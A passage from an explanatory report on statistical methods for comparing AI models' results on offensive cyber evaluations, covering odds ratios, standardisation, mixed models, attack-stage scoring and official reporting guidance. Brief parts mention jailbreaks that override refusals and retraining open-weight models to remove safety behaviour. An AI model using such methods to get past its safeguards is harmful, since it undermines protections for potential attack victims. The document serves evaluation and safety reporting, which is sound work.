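| Binary analysis | 40 × 45 / 250 = 7.2 | 160 × 5 / 250 = 3.2 | 2.25 |
| Sum | 29.4 | 16.4 | 1.79 |

The combined odds ratio is 29.4/16.4 = 1.79, so New's odds of success are about 1.8 times Old's. This does not mean that New solves 1.8 times as many tasks. If the evaluator ignores the categories, the odds ratio is (145 × 135) / (205 × 215) = 0.44, which seems to favour Old.

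The formula gives more weight to categories that provide more information about the difference between the models. Web exploitation has 61% of the weight but 29% of the attempts, because both models made many attempts there and their success rates were close to 50%.

Mantel and Haenszel also provide a significance test. The models solved 205 reconnaissance tasks between them, and New made a fifth of the reconnaissance attempts, so if the models were equally good, we would expect 41 of those successes to be New's. The expected numbers for web exploitation and binary analysis are 55 and 36, which brings the total to 132. New had 145 successes. This excess of 13 gives a χ² of 6.4, and chance alone would produce a value at least that large about 1% of the time. The test assumes that the attempts are independent, so an evaluator who ran the same task several times would need to adjust for the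 repeats.

Keiding and Clayton argue that an average odds ratio is useful only when the odds ratios are similar across categories. Mantel and Haenszel thought that they rarely would be, and presented their figure as an average. In this example the category odds ratios range from 1.5 to 2.25, so 1.79 is a fair summary. If New's odds ratio were 4 in one category and 0.25 in another, the average might be close to 1 and hide both differences. Mantel and Haenszel recommend looking at the individual categories as well.

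### Splitting the gap into skill and task mix

An evaluator may want to know how much of a gap in pooled rates comes from the task mix. Keiding and Clayton describe a method that Kitagawa published in 1955 and that demographers still use:

difference in pooled rates = sum of (difference in success rates × average share) + sum of (difference in shares × average success rate)

A category's share is its proportion of a model's attempts. Each difference is New's figure minus Old's, and each average is the mean of the two models' figures. In percentage points, the results are:

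| Category | Effect of success rates | Effect of task mix |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | +3.6 | −36.4 |
| Web exploitation | +2.9 | 0.0 |
| Binary analysis | +3.6 | +6.4 |
| Total | +10.0 | −30.0 |

The totals match the earlier split of New's 20-point deficit between skill and task mix.

In this example the skill effect is 10 points with either model's mix, so averaging the two results makes no difference. Averaging matters when the lead varies between categories. If New had solved 80 of the 200 binary analysis tasks instead of 40, its lead in that category would be 30 points. The skill effect would then be 12.9 points with Old's mix and 21.4 with New's, and Kitagawa's method would give their average, 17.1.

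Only the total effect of the task mix is meaningful, because its split between categories depends on the baseline from which success rates are measured. In the table, which uses a baseline of zero, the extra binary analysis tasks appear to have helped New by 6.4 points, although they were its hardest tasks. This happens because the formula counts the successes New gained in binary analysis in one row and those it lost in reconnaissance in another. With a baseline of 50%, each of the two categories contributes −15 points and the total is still −30.

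A similar calculation works with ratios. New's pooled rate is 0.67 times Old's, which is the indirect ratio (1.32) multiplied by a factor of 0.51 for the harder task mix. Keiding and Clayton credit this version to Miettinen.

Both versions count every difference except the category mix as skill. If New had a larger budget, or if the evaluator counted Old's refusals as failures, the "skill" effect would include those differences.

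### Regression and mixed models

Regression can adjust for several differences at once. In logistic regression, the simplest version for this problem is

log-odds of success = term for the category + term for the model

A logistic regression that adjusts for task category, fitted to all 700 attempts, gives New an odds ratio of 1.77 against Old, close to the Mantel–Haenszel figure. The evaluator can then add terms for other differences, such as the token budget or the number of steps allowed.

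This version assumes that New's advantage, measured as an odds ratio, is the same in every category. The statistician William Cochran argued in 1954 that when success rates vary widely, a constant difference is more likely in log-odds than in percentage points. New's lead here is constant in percentage points, so the regression fits it only approximately. Letting the advantage vary between categories would improve the fit, but the regression would no longer give a single estimate of New's advantage.

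Regression can also supply the expected counts for indirect standardisation. *Direct risk standardisation* explains how statisticians use logistic regression to estimate each patient's chance of death, then add up these chances for each hospital. The resulting ratios still have the same weakness, because each reflects the hospital's own mix of patients.

A mixed model goes further and estimates the difficulty of each task:

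log-odds of success = capability of the model − difficulty of the task

The statistical model is called "mixed" because it treats task difficulties as random draws from a wider population of tasks but treats the AI systems' capabilities as fixed. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) uses a mixed model to compare the accuracy of AI systems under different conditions. It includes a separate term for each prompt because the same prompts appear in every condition, and it reports the effects as odds ratios.

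Mixed models can correct for differences in difficulty that the category labels miss, but they need tasks that several AI models have attempted. If Old and New had no tasks in common, and no other AI model had attempted their tasks, the data could not show whether New's tasks were harder or New was weaker. A mixed model without category terms would then treat both sets of tasks as samples from the same population, and therefore as equally hard on average, so it would put Old ahead.

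### What NIST proposes

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes CAISI, recommended wider use of mixed models. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two things that a benchmark score might measure. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a model does on the exact questions in the benchmark. *Generalized accuracy* is how well it would do on all the similar questions that the benchmark could have included.

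Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy can have very different margins of error. Suppose that New always solves the same 45 of its 50 reconnaissance tasks and always fails the other five. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 90%, and running the tasks again would give no new information. But a different set of 50 tasks might have been easier or harder, so as an estimate of generalized accuracy, 90% has a standard error of about 4 points, which can be reduced only by adding more tasks.

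When an evaluator standardises the scores by applying New's 90% to Old's 200 reconnaissance tasks, most of which New never attempted, the calculation relies on New's generalized accuracy. A margin of error for benchmark accuracy would make the result look too certain.

Keller and colleagues tested their methods on simulated data and on the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in many languages). None is a cyber benchmark, and the study was about measuring uncertainty, not correcting for unequal task mixes.

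According to NIST's *New Report*, the mixed models gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from simple averages, but with narrower margins of error. For benchmark accuracy, the margins were too wide when calculated with a common formula that divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. Two AI models could also differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

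The mixed models also showed patterns that an average would hide. The language models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, solving word problems about tables and checking logical arguments. Results varied more from question to question on the table problems than on the logical arguments, but were more consistent when the models answered the same question repeatedly. On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were especially hard for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models.

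NIST acknowledges that mixed models rely on more assumptions than simple averages do, although evaluators can check some of them against the data. The narrower margins are justified only if the assumptions are roughly right.

### A category that only one model attempted

No adjustment can supply results for tasks a model never attempted. Suppose that Old had never attempted binary analysis. With equal weights for the three categories, its average would be between 43.3%, if it would have failed every binary analysis task, and 76.7%, if it would have solved them all. New's average is 56.7%, which is within that range, so we could not tell from the data which model was better overall.

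Direct standardisation has no binary analysis rate to use for Old. Without that rate, indirect standardisation cannot calculate how many binary analysis tasks to expect New to solve. The Mantel–Haenszel formula gives binary analysis zero weight, so its result covers only reconnaissance and web exploitation.

Regression is riskier because it can produce an answer without warning. The Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio for the other two categories is 1.68. If New had the same advantage in binary analysis, its 20% success rate there would imply about 13% for Old. This is close to the 10% in the original example only because New's advantage was fairly similar across categories. If Old had refused every binary analysis task because it could not do them, its true rate could have been zero.

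### Differences in difficulty within a category

A second reversal can hide inside a category. Suppose that the web exploitation tasks were a mixture of easy and hard ones:

| Web exploitation tasks | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 18 of 20 (90%) | 56 of 80 (70%) |
| Hard | 32 of 80 (40%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| All | 50 of 100 (50%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |

The totals are the same as before, but Old now scores 20 points higher on both easy and hard tasks. Any method that uses only the three original categories would still show New 10 points ahead in web exploitation.

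Keiding and Clayton describe a real example from the Danish statistician Harald Westergaard, who studied the deaths of Danish doctors between 1815 and 1870. He counted 341 deaths, compared with the 301 expected at the death rates of Danish men of the same ages. Adjusting for age alone misleadingly made medicine look like an unhealthy profession, because doctors spent about 80% of those years in Copenhagen or provincial towns. When Westergaard used separate death rates for Copenhagen, the towns and the countryside, the expected number rose to 392, and doctors seemed healthier than other men.

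Westergaard advised dividing the data further until the results stopped changing. With cyber tasks, this quickly leaves too few attempts in each group, and some groups will have results for only one model. Dividing tasks by their stated difficulty may not help much, since the labels on GPQA-Diamond and FrontierCyber poorly predicted what was hard for AI models. Running both models on the same tasks avoids the problem, because each task is then its own group.

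### Odds ratios can change without confounding

Only part of the gap between the adjusted odds ratio of 1.79 and the unadjusted one of 0.44 comes from the task mix. An overall odds ratio can be lower than the odds ratios within categories even when both models get the same mix. In the earlier example, the odds ratio was 9 within categories and 5.4 overall.

The same thing happens with Old and New. If both had faced their combined task mix, their overall rates would have been 46.4% and 56.4%, an odds ratio of 1.49. This is slightly lower than the odds ratio in any of the three categories, even though the mixes are now identical. The fall from 1.79 to 1.49 is a property of odds ratios, and only the further fall to 0.44 comes from the unequal mix.

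*Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) stresses that this property, called noncollapsibility, is distinct from confounding and that either can occur without the other. According to *Rothman diagrams* (2023), noncollapsibility can move an odds ratio towards 1 but never past it, so it could make New's lead look smaller but could not put Old ahead. Noncollapsibility does not affect differences in success rates.

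## Which combined figure answers the question being asked?

The right figure depends on why the two models' task mixes differ and on what the reader wants to know. If an evaluator chose the tasks, comparing the models within categories is usually best. If the models chose their own tasks, or refused some, the pooled rate may describe their behaviour better. If one weak skill is enough to stop an attack, an average may be the wrong score to use, even with equal weights.

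### The same numbers can support opposite decisions

*The Role of Exchangeability in Inference* (Lindley and Novick, 1979) uses the same numbers in two examples. In the first, 40 of 80 patients receive a treatment, and some recover. In the second, 40 plants are of a white variety and 40 are of a black variety, and some give a high yield.

| | Treated patients, or white plants | Untreated patients, or black plants |
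|---|---|---|
| Men, or tall plants | 18 of 30 (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Women, or short plants | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| All | 20 of 40 (50%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

Treated patients recovered more often than untreated patients overall, but less often among both men and women. Lindley and Novick would not give the treatment even to a patient whose sex they did not know. If that patient is equally likely to be a man or a woman, the chance of recovery is 40% with the treatment and 50% without it. The treatment looked better overall only because three quarters of the treated patients were men, who recovered more often than women with or without the treatment.

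For the plants, Lindley and Novick recommend the white variety, although it did worse among both tall and short plants. Variety affects height, and tall plants yield more. Of the 40 white plants, 30 grew tall, compared with 10 of the 40 black plants. Comparing only plants of equal height would leave out this benefit of choosing the white variety.

Lindley and Novick explained the difference through "exchangeability", which means roughly that one can treat a new patient or plant as just another member of a group in the data. They avoided the language of causes because they thought the concept poorly defined. Pearl, who reports that Lindley later regretted this choice, gives a causal rule instead. To estimate the effect of a treatment, an analyst should split the data by a third factor if two conditions hold:

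- The treatment does not affect the factor.
- Splitting by the factor removes every association between treatment and outcome that the treatment did not cause.

A patient's sex meets the first condition, but a plant's height does not. Pearl shows that both causal structures can produce the same data, so a larger sample would not reveal which table to use. The analyst has to know something about what produced the data. Sometimes neither table is right, because another, unrecorded factor influenced both the treatment and the outcome.

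Splitting the data more finely does not always get the analyst closer to the truth. Pearl imagines a study in which students who smoke get higher grades than non-smokers overall, lower grades than non-smokers of the same age, and higher grades than non-smokers of the same age and parental income. So Westergaard's advice to keep dividing the data until the results stop changing is safe only if the analyst chooses suitable factors.

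### The Berkeley admissions dispute

The best-known dispute over whether to split the data concerns graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in autumn 1973. Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, report that the university admitted about 44% of 8,442 male applicants and 35% of 4,321 female applicants. (The often-repeated story that this led to a lawsuit is false, according to *Simpson's Paradox and Statistical Urban Legends* (2016).)

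Applicants applied to one of 101 departments. Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, give the figures for the six largest:

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
| A | 62% of 825 | 82% of 108 |
| B | 63% of 560 | 68% of 25 |
| C | 37% of 325 | 34% of 593 |
| D | 33% of 417 | 35% of 375 |
| E | 28% of 191 | 24% of 393 |
| F | 6% of 373 | 7% of 341 |
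| All six | 45% of 2,691 | 30% of 1,835 |

Women had the higher admission rate in four departments and men in two, so the reversal is not quite complete. About half of the men applied to departments A and B, which were the easiest to get into, compared with 7% of the women. When Freedman and colleagues weighted the departments the same way for both sexes, the average admission rates were 39% for men and 43% for women.

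Even that 4-point lead depends on which mix of departments is used. Almost all of it comes from department A, where the women's admission rate was 20 points higher but only 108 women applied. If both sexes' rates are weighted by the women's mix of departments, the average is about 30% for each.

In the original 1975 study, Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell concluded that the admissions committees showed no pattern of discrimination. They found that women tended to apply to departments that were hard to get into. According to Bhadane and colleagues, Bickel and colleagues attributed the overall gap to biases in society. But applicants' sex may have influenced which departments they chose. If so, department is more like a plant's height than a patient's sex, and splitting by department leaves out part of the effect of being a woman.

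Whether to leave that part out depends on the question. If the question is how committees treated the applications they received, a comparison within departments is appropriate. Pearl has suggested imagining that every woman kept her choice of department but changed her sex on the form. For the six largest departments, the comparison using the women's own mix of departments estimates what would happen, and it shows almost no difference. As Bhadane and colleagues point out, such an average difference could be zero even if some departments favoured men and others favoured women. If the question is whether women who applied to Berkeley were as likely as men to get in, the overall rates are the right comparison, and they show that women were less likely to get in.

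The statistician William Kruskal further objected that even the comparison within departments can mislead if something unrecorded affected both an applicant's choice of department and the chance of admission. Suppose a department admits 80% of strongly qualified men and 40% of other men, but only 60% of strongly qualified women and 20% of other women. If half of the men who apply and all of the women are strongly qualified, the department admits 60% of each sex, even though its admission rate is 20 points lower for women at each level of qualification.

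Bhadane and colleagues say later work on the Berkeley data has mostly ignored this problem, and they developed statistical tests that allow for a hidden factor of this kind.

### When the model chooses its own tasks

In a cyber evaluation, the third factor is task category. If an evaluator gave Old mostly reconnaissance tasks and New mostly binary analysis tasks, the difference in mix comes from the evaluator's decisions, so the evaluator should compare the models within categories or standardise the rates.

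The rule is harder to apply when evaluators give a model harder tasks because it is stronger, as they sometimes do. The task mix is then an indirect effect of the model's skill, so under Pearl's first condition the evaluator should not split the results by category. But the pooled rate would then combine the model's skill with the evaluator's response to it, which makes it of little use. It is more useful to compare models with the tasks held fixed, as with the Berkeley committees.

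When an AI agent can choose its own targets, its choices are part of how well it performs. Suppose that Old and New each attack 100 company networks. On each network, they have time to try either a web application or a compiled program:

| Approach | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Web exploitation | 63 of 90 (70%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Binary analysis | 1 of 10 (10%) | 14 of 70 (20%) |
| All networks | 64 of 100 (64%) | 38 of 100 (38%) |

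New is better at both approaches but usually picks the harder one. For a company worried about unsupervised agents, the pooled rates are the relevant figures, and Old is the greater threat. Standardising them would credit New with choosing the easier approach more often than it did. But a human attacker could tell New to try the web application every time. If its 80% success rate held up, New would then break into more networks than Old.

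It might not hold up, for the reason Kruskal gave. New may have tried web exploitation only on the 30 networks with the weakest websites. The evaluator could check this by assigning the approach at random.

### What can the model do, and what will the product do?

A model can also choose to refuse a task, so how to count refusals depends on the question too. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) says that developers often test a model's cyber skills before adding safeguards to find its maximum ability, again afterwards to see how well the safeguards work, and once more as close to release as possible. The two later tests show how the product will behave.

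Kassianik and colleagues' first runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the model refused 106 of 117 times and solved the other 11, give three different answers:

- *What will the product do for this user?* It will solve about 9% of the tasks, counting refusals as failures.
- *What can the model do?* The answer could be anywhere from 9% to 100%, since these runs do not show whether it could have solved the tasks it refused. The later score of 87%, from a verified account, is much more informative.
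- *How often does the model succeed when it agrees to try?* It succeeded every time. This figure is a poor basis for comparing models, because each model has selected its own tasks.

The product's score can also differ between users, so a single figure for "the deployed product" may describe only one kind of account. Readers can interpret the same figure differently. A score of 9% would disappoint a security team that pays for help testing its own systems, while a safety evaluator might take it as a sign that the safeguards work.

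Attackers may get more help than a low product score suggests, because they can reword a refused request. The Frontier Model Forum therefore suggests trying each request several times, over longer conversations, and with "jailbreaks", which are prompts meant to override a refusal. It also notes that safety training changes a model's behaviour without removing the ability, and that further training can undo this change. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can retrain it. Their score without refusals is probably the better guide to the risk.

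### Splitting by something the model affects

Evaluators can also go wrong by splitting results that they should have left together. Suppose that Old and New each make 100 runs of a simulated attack with several stages:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached the last stage | 20 | 80 |
| Runs that finished the attack | 16 | 48 |
| Success rate at the last stage | 80% | 60% |
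| Success rate over all runs | 16% | 48% |

New looks worse at the last stage, but it finishes the attack three times as often. The overall rate is the right one for comparing the two models as attackers here, because reaching the last stage depends partly on the model's own skill, just as height depended partly on the plant's variety.

The remedies for an unequal task mix would give the wrong answer here. Suppose an evaluator treats "reached the last stage" and "did not reach it" as two categories. Old succeeds on 80% of runs in the first category and New on 60%, and neither succeeds on any in the second. Half of the 200 runs reached the last stage, so standardising to the combined mix gives Old 40% and New 30%. This removes New's main advantage, that it reaches the last stage much more often.

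New may be at least as good as Old at the last stage. Suppose that 20 of the 100 simulated networks are poorly defended, and that Old reaches the last stage only on those and finishes 16, or 80%. New reaches the last stage on the same 20 networks and finishes 18, or 90%. It also reaches the last stage on 60 better-defended networks and finishes 30, or 50%, which brings its total to 48 out of 80, as in the table. New does better on the networks where both models reached the last stage, but its overall rate at that stage is lower because it also faced harder networks.

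The table is equally consistent with New being worse at the last stage. An evaluator could test this by starting both models at that stage, with the same access to the same networks. Lindley and Novick, citing the psychologist Frederic Lord, similarly point out that the plant data do not show how much a white plant would yield if someone *made* it grow tall.

The same problem arises with anything else that happens during a run, because a model's skill affects how many steps it takes, how much it spends, which tools it uses and whether it runs out of time. For example, comparing only runs of more than 50 steps would leave out the tasks that a good model solved quickly. Difficulty labels can cause the same problem if the evaluator calls a task "hard" because one of the models being compared failed it.

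A factor fixed before the treatment is not always safe to split by. In an example from Pearl, two hidden causes influence such a factor. One also influences the treatment, and the other also influences the outcome. Splitting by the factor creates an association between the two hidden causes, and so between the treatment and the outcome. But in an ordinary cyber test, where the evaluator sorts the tasks into categories before any model attempts them, the categories should usually be safe to use.

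### Does an average suit offensive skill?

Even when two models attempt the same tasks, an average may not describe the threat they pose. Compare a specialist, which succeeds on 90% of tasks in two categories and 10% in a third, with an all-rounder that succeeds on 60% in all three:

| | Specialist | All-rounder |
|---|---|---|
| Success rates | 90%, 90%, 10% | 60%, 60%, 60% |
| Mean | 63.3% | 60.0% |
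| Product | 0.081 | 0.216 |
| Minimum | 10% | 60% |
| Maximum | 90% | 60% |

The specialist has the higher mean and maximum, and the all-rounder has the higher product and minimum. Each figure suits a different question about the threat:

- **Mean:** How many separate jobs could the model do, if it received equal numbers from each category?
- **Product:** How likely is the model to complete an attack that needs all three skills, one after another?
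- **Minimum:** Which skill is most likely to stop the model?
- **Maximum:** How good is the model at the one thing it does best? This matters if a single skill is dangerous by itself, or if the attacker can get the other skills elsewhere.

The choice of combined figure can change how models rank on published scores. Muse Spark 1.1 and Kimi K3 tie on Booz Allen's index, which is a mean of two parts. Kimi K3 would rank higher on the minimum of the two parts (38 against 20), and Muse Spark would rank higher on the maximum (56 against 38).

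If both models attempted the same tasks, none of the four figures can rank a model that is better in every category below the other. The equal-weights proof covers the mean, and the product and the minimum also keep the right order. The better model has a higher rate in the weaker model's best category, so its maximum must be higher too.

### What the product assumes

The product of the category success rates is the chance of completing an attack only if the attack needs each skill exactly once and the model gets only one try at each step. Each step must also be as hard as the test tasks in its category, and success at one step must be independent of success at the others.

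Independence is often doubtful, because a company with a careless website may be careless elsewhere too. Suppose that the all-rounder has a 90% chance at each step against half of its targets and a 30% chance at each step against the other half. Its average at each step is still 60%, but it completes the attack against 38% of targets:

(0.9³ + 0.3³) / 2 = 0.378

The product of the averages, 21.6%, is much too low. Without assuming independence, the category rates show only that the chance of completing the attack is no higher than the lowest of them. That chance is between 0% and 10% for the specialist and between 0% and 60% for the all-rounder.

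Allowing up to three independent tries at each step would raise the share of attacks completed to 27% for the specialist and 82% for the all-rounder. A real attacker may not get three tries, since a failed one could alert the defenders.

The all-rounder is the greater threat when it works alone, but the specialist can be the greater threat when someone with the skill it lacks helps it. If that person carries out the specialist's weak step and always succeeds, the specialist completes 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of attacks. The same help with any one step raises the all-rounder to only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%.

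### Bottlenecks in an attack

Google DeepMind has proposed a way of evaluating cyber skills that concentrates on the steps most likely to hold an attacker back. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, define a bottleneck as a stage of an attack where the attacker faces significant hurdles and the defender has a better chance of stopping the attack. Their method has four steps:

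1. Collect a set of typical attacks, such as phishing and the use of unknown software flaws. They drew on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks.
2. Find the bottlenecks in each attack by asking how much time, effort and knowledge each stage demands, and how hard it is to repeat against many targets.
3. Design tests that measure how far a model reduces those costs.
4. Combine the results into a "cost differential score". The paper suggests a weighted average, with weights based on how common or how critical each attack or bottleneck is.

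A weighted average suits measures of time or money better than it suits success rates, because the time and money spent on an attack add up across its stages. The choice of weights can change which model ranks higher, though. Suppose an attack takes 2 days of reconnaissance, 20 days of finding and exploiting a flaw, and 3 days of other work. One model cuts the first and last parts by 90% but does not help with the flaw. Its plain average saving is 60%, but it saves only 4.5 of the 25 days, or 18%. Another model only halves the work on the flaw. Its plain average saving is 17%, but it saves 10 days, or 40%. Weighting each stage's saving by the days the stage normally takes gives the correct totals.

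Even a well-weighted average of costs cannot account for a step the attacker cannot complete, however much they spend. If neither the attacker nor the model can find a flaw, faster reconnaissance does not make the attack possible.

Rodriguez and colleagues tried their 50 new challenges on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model far behind today's. It solved 40% of the challenges in operational security (avoiding detection and hiding who is responsible), 30% in malware development, 11% in information gathering and reconnaissance, and 6% in exploiting vulnerabilities. The mean of these four figures is 22%, and their product is less than 0.1%. The product is only a rough guide to the model's chance of completing an attack, because the figures are shares of challenges solved, not chances of success on a single try. Rodriguez and colleagues judged the model incapable of carrying out a full attack, which is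 clearer from the product than from the mean.

The paper also found that existing evaluations often neglected evasion and the ability to keep access to a system. An untested category cannot lower a mean, product or minimum, so a model could look capable of a whole attack when the score omits its real bottleneck.

### Matching the score to a threat scenario

The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to start from threat scenarios that describe the attacker, the weakness they exploit, the course of the attack and the amount of damage. Developers can then test the steps where AI help would make the most difference. The Forum found that its members' safety policies usually include versions of two thresholds, one for AI that helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks and one for AI that carries out whole attacks without human help.

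The wording of a threshold can show which kind of score fits it. One of Meta's thresholds, as the Forum listed it in January 2026, is the automated compromise of a well-protected corporate network from start to finish. A model must complete every necessary step, so a high mean score would not be enough. OpenAI's "High" threshold covers a model that removes existing limits on the scale of attacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. Either ability is sufficient, so the higher of the two scores fits this threshold better than their average, which could be low even for a model that has clearly crossed it.

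The specialist with a skilled human partner fits neither of the two common thresholds well. The Forum notes that the policies generally set no thresholds for highly skilled, well-resourced attackers, although these attackers may be able to do the most harm. For them, a model's best category could matter more than its average or its weakest category.

The Forum recommends basing these decisions on several evaluations together, and says it is still unclear exactly which combination of evidence is sufficient. A cyber range measures directly how often a model completes a whole attack, so the evaluator does not have to estimate this by multiplying category rates and assuming they are independent. But the Forum warns that ranges may have no active defenders, in which case a high completion rate could overstate the model's chances against a company that is watching its network.

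## How should cyber results be broken down and reported?

A report on a cyber evaluation should give the number of tasks each model attempted and solved in every category, along with one overall score on the tasks that all the models attempted. Readers can then check for a reversal themselves. Results split by category can still mislead, though, because many categories contain too few tasks to show reliably which model is better, and an analyst who chooses the categories after seeing the results can make either model look good.

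### What do readers need to rule out a reversal?

One sentence can be enough to show that the equal-weights proof applies, which rules out a reversal in the pooled rate: "Every model attempted the same tasks the same number of times, and we counted refusals and crashes as failures."

If that sentence would not be true, readers need the following for each model in each category:

- how many tasks the evaluator offered, and how many attempts the model started
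- how many attempts succeeded, and how many the model refused
- how many attempts the evaluator excluded, and why
- the budget for each attempt, in money, tokens or steps

Reports of cyber results should also include the test suite version, the weights behind any combined score and the reason for them, and each model's score on the tasks that both models attempted.

The next two tables show what a full report could look like. **All the figures are invented.** Each model made two attempts at each task. Success rates count refusals as failures, and the rates in brackets exclude refused attempts.

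| Category | Model | Tasks offered | Attempts started | Successes | Refusals | Excluded | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Old | 60 | 120 | 96 | 0 | 0 | 80% (80%) |
| | New | 20 | 40 | 36 | 0 | 0 | 90% (90%) |
| Web exploitation | Old | 40 | 80 | 36 | 10 | 0 | 45% (51%) |
| | New | 40 | 80 | 48 | 0 | 2 | 62% (62%) |
| Binary analysis | Old | 20 | 40 | 4 | 20 | 0 | 10% (20%) |
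| | New | 60 | 120 | 30 | 6 | 0 | 25% (26%) |
| Pooled | Old | 120 | 240 | 136 | 30 | 0 | 57% (65%) |
| | New | 120 | 240 | 114 | 6 | 2 | 48% (49%) |

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Suite version | 1.0 | 2.0 (40 reconnaissance tasks retired, 40 binary analysis tasks added) |
| Budget per attempt | $5 in every category | $5 in every category |
| Reason for exclusions | none excluded | server crashes |
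| Category weights | one third each, because the suite is meant to cover three skills equally | the same |
| Category average | 45.0% | 58.8% |
| Score on the 80 shared tasks | 72 of 160 (45%) | 95 of 158 (60%) |

Old's pooled rate is 9 points higher, but New leads by 10 to 17 points in every category. The reversal is due to the mix of tasks offered, as half of Old's were reconnaissance and half of New's were binary analysis. Leaving out refusals would widen Old's pooled lead to 16 points. The two crashed attempts hardly matter, because New's web exploitation rate would be between 60% and 62.5% whatever their outcome.

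If a report gave only the category percentages, readers could see that New leads in each category, but not why its pooled rate is lower or that its 90% in reconnaissance comes from only 20 tasks.

Evaluators could also publish the result of every attempt, identifying each task by a number instead of its name. Readers could then regroup the tasks and compare the models task by task.

### What does official guidance ask for?

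In January 2026, CAISI published NIST AI 800-2, a draft voluntary guide to automated benchmark tests. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The comment period ended on 31 March, and NIST does not seem to have published a final version by early December. NIST's announcement of the draft does not mention results by category.

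The centre, now called CAISSI, has since moved on to testing uplift, meaning how much AI help improves what people can do. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is a call for comments, open until 22 February, on a draft about measuring it.

A second guide, *Best Practice*, comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes in nine countries and the European Union. It builds on the NIST draft and is for evaluators who don't work for the model's developer. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the guide's completion in July.

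The network's guide comes close to recommending results by category. It advises evaluators to check whether the skill they are testing has separate components, and to measure these separately or in a way that does not confuse them. In a cyber evaluation, this would mean separating web exploitation from binary analysis. Evaluators should also use the same scoring rules for every model, though prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find each model's best performance.

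But the guide has no section on reporting and excludes the interpretation of results from its scope. It also excludes refusal tests and evaluations of AI agents, although it notes many of its practices apply to agents too. Both exclusions matter for cyber evaluations, most of which test agents.

In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the website of Canada's industry department (ISED), the Canadian AI Safety Institute asks evaluators to disclose the purpose of the test, the method, the model's version and settings, the uncertainty in the results, and any conflicts of interest. It also warns that an AI judge can miscount refusals, and suggests that people check a sample. The post does not discuss results by category or the number of excluded attempts.

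Some cyber information is too dangerous to publish. ISED recommends withholding sensitive test questions and details of successful jailbreaks, while describing how the evaluators made and checked the dataset. Publishing counts by category should rarely be dangerous, because knowing that a model solved 30 of 120 binary analysis attempts would not help anyone carry out an attack.

### Two recent developer reports

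Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a fairly detailed breakdown. The company tested Beam (its first open-weight model) and several other models on 50 capture-the-flag challenges from Irregular. Forty of these test single skills, and the other ten are from CyScenarioBench. Each model could issue up to 1,000 commands per challenge.

| Difficulty | Challenges | Solved by Beam | Results across all the models |
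|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14 | 9 | most solved all or nearly all |
| Medium | 21 | about half | roughly half to two thirds |
| Hard | 14 | second-highest number | between one and six each |
| Expert | 1 | 0 | one model solved it |

The two best models solved 31 of the 50 challenges. All the models seem to have faced the same 50, so differences in task mix cannot have reversed the totals.

The breakdown shows that Beam was one of the best models on hard challenges but failed five easy ones, while most models solved nearly all the easy ones. A total would hide this pattern. Refusals could explain it, because Reflection AI trained Beam to refuse harmful cyber requests. The company also attributes some of Beam's limits to an agent program that the company had not adapted for cyber tasks. The results don't include refusal counts for the cyber challenges, so readers cannot tell how much either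 explanation matters. The results also lack margins of error and the number of attempts per challenge.

The same report gives more detail about its biology tests. In one test, Beam had three attempts at each of ten tasks and succeeded in 23 of the 28 attempts it completed, or 82%. Reflection AI left out the other two attempts, which ran out of time after Beam repeatedly used its tools incorrectly. Counting them as failures seems fairer, because the mistakes were Beam's own, and gives 23 of 30, or 77%. Leaving out both those attempts and Beam's one refusal gives 23 of 27, or 85%. Readers can calculate all three figures because the report gives the counts.

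*Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026), which covers an older model, gives much less detail. It reports a 7.5% improvement over Nova 1.0 Pro on the 40 challenges in Cybench when the models received guidance. If this means percentage points, the difference is three challenges. Even if Nova 2.0 Lite solved those three and everything its predecessor had solved, the difference could be chance, because if two equally good models differed on three challenges, one of them would solve all three a quarter of the time.

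Krishna and colleagues describe performance by category, but only in words and examples. Most of the improvement came from easy challenges. In one binary analysis task, Nova 2.0 Lite found the flaw but could not exploit it, while in one web challenge it completed all four subtasks. These examples suggest that the model is stronger in web exploitation than in binary analysis, but they do not show by how much.

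The report shows the best result from Nova 2.0 Lite's three reasoning modes on tests of cyber knowledge. Picking the best of several results tends to exaggerate a model's ability. If the three modes were equally good and each score had an independent standard error of 2 points, the best score would be about 1.7 points too high on average.

### How much information do reports usually leave out?

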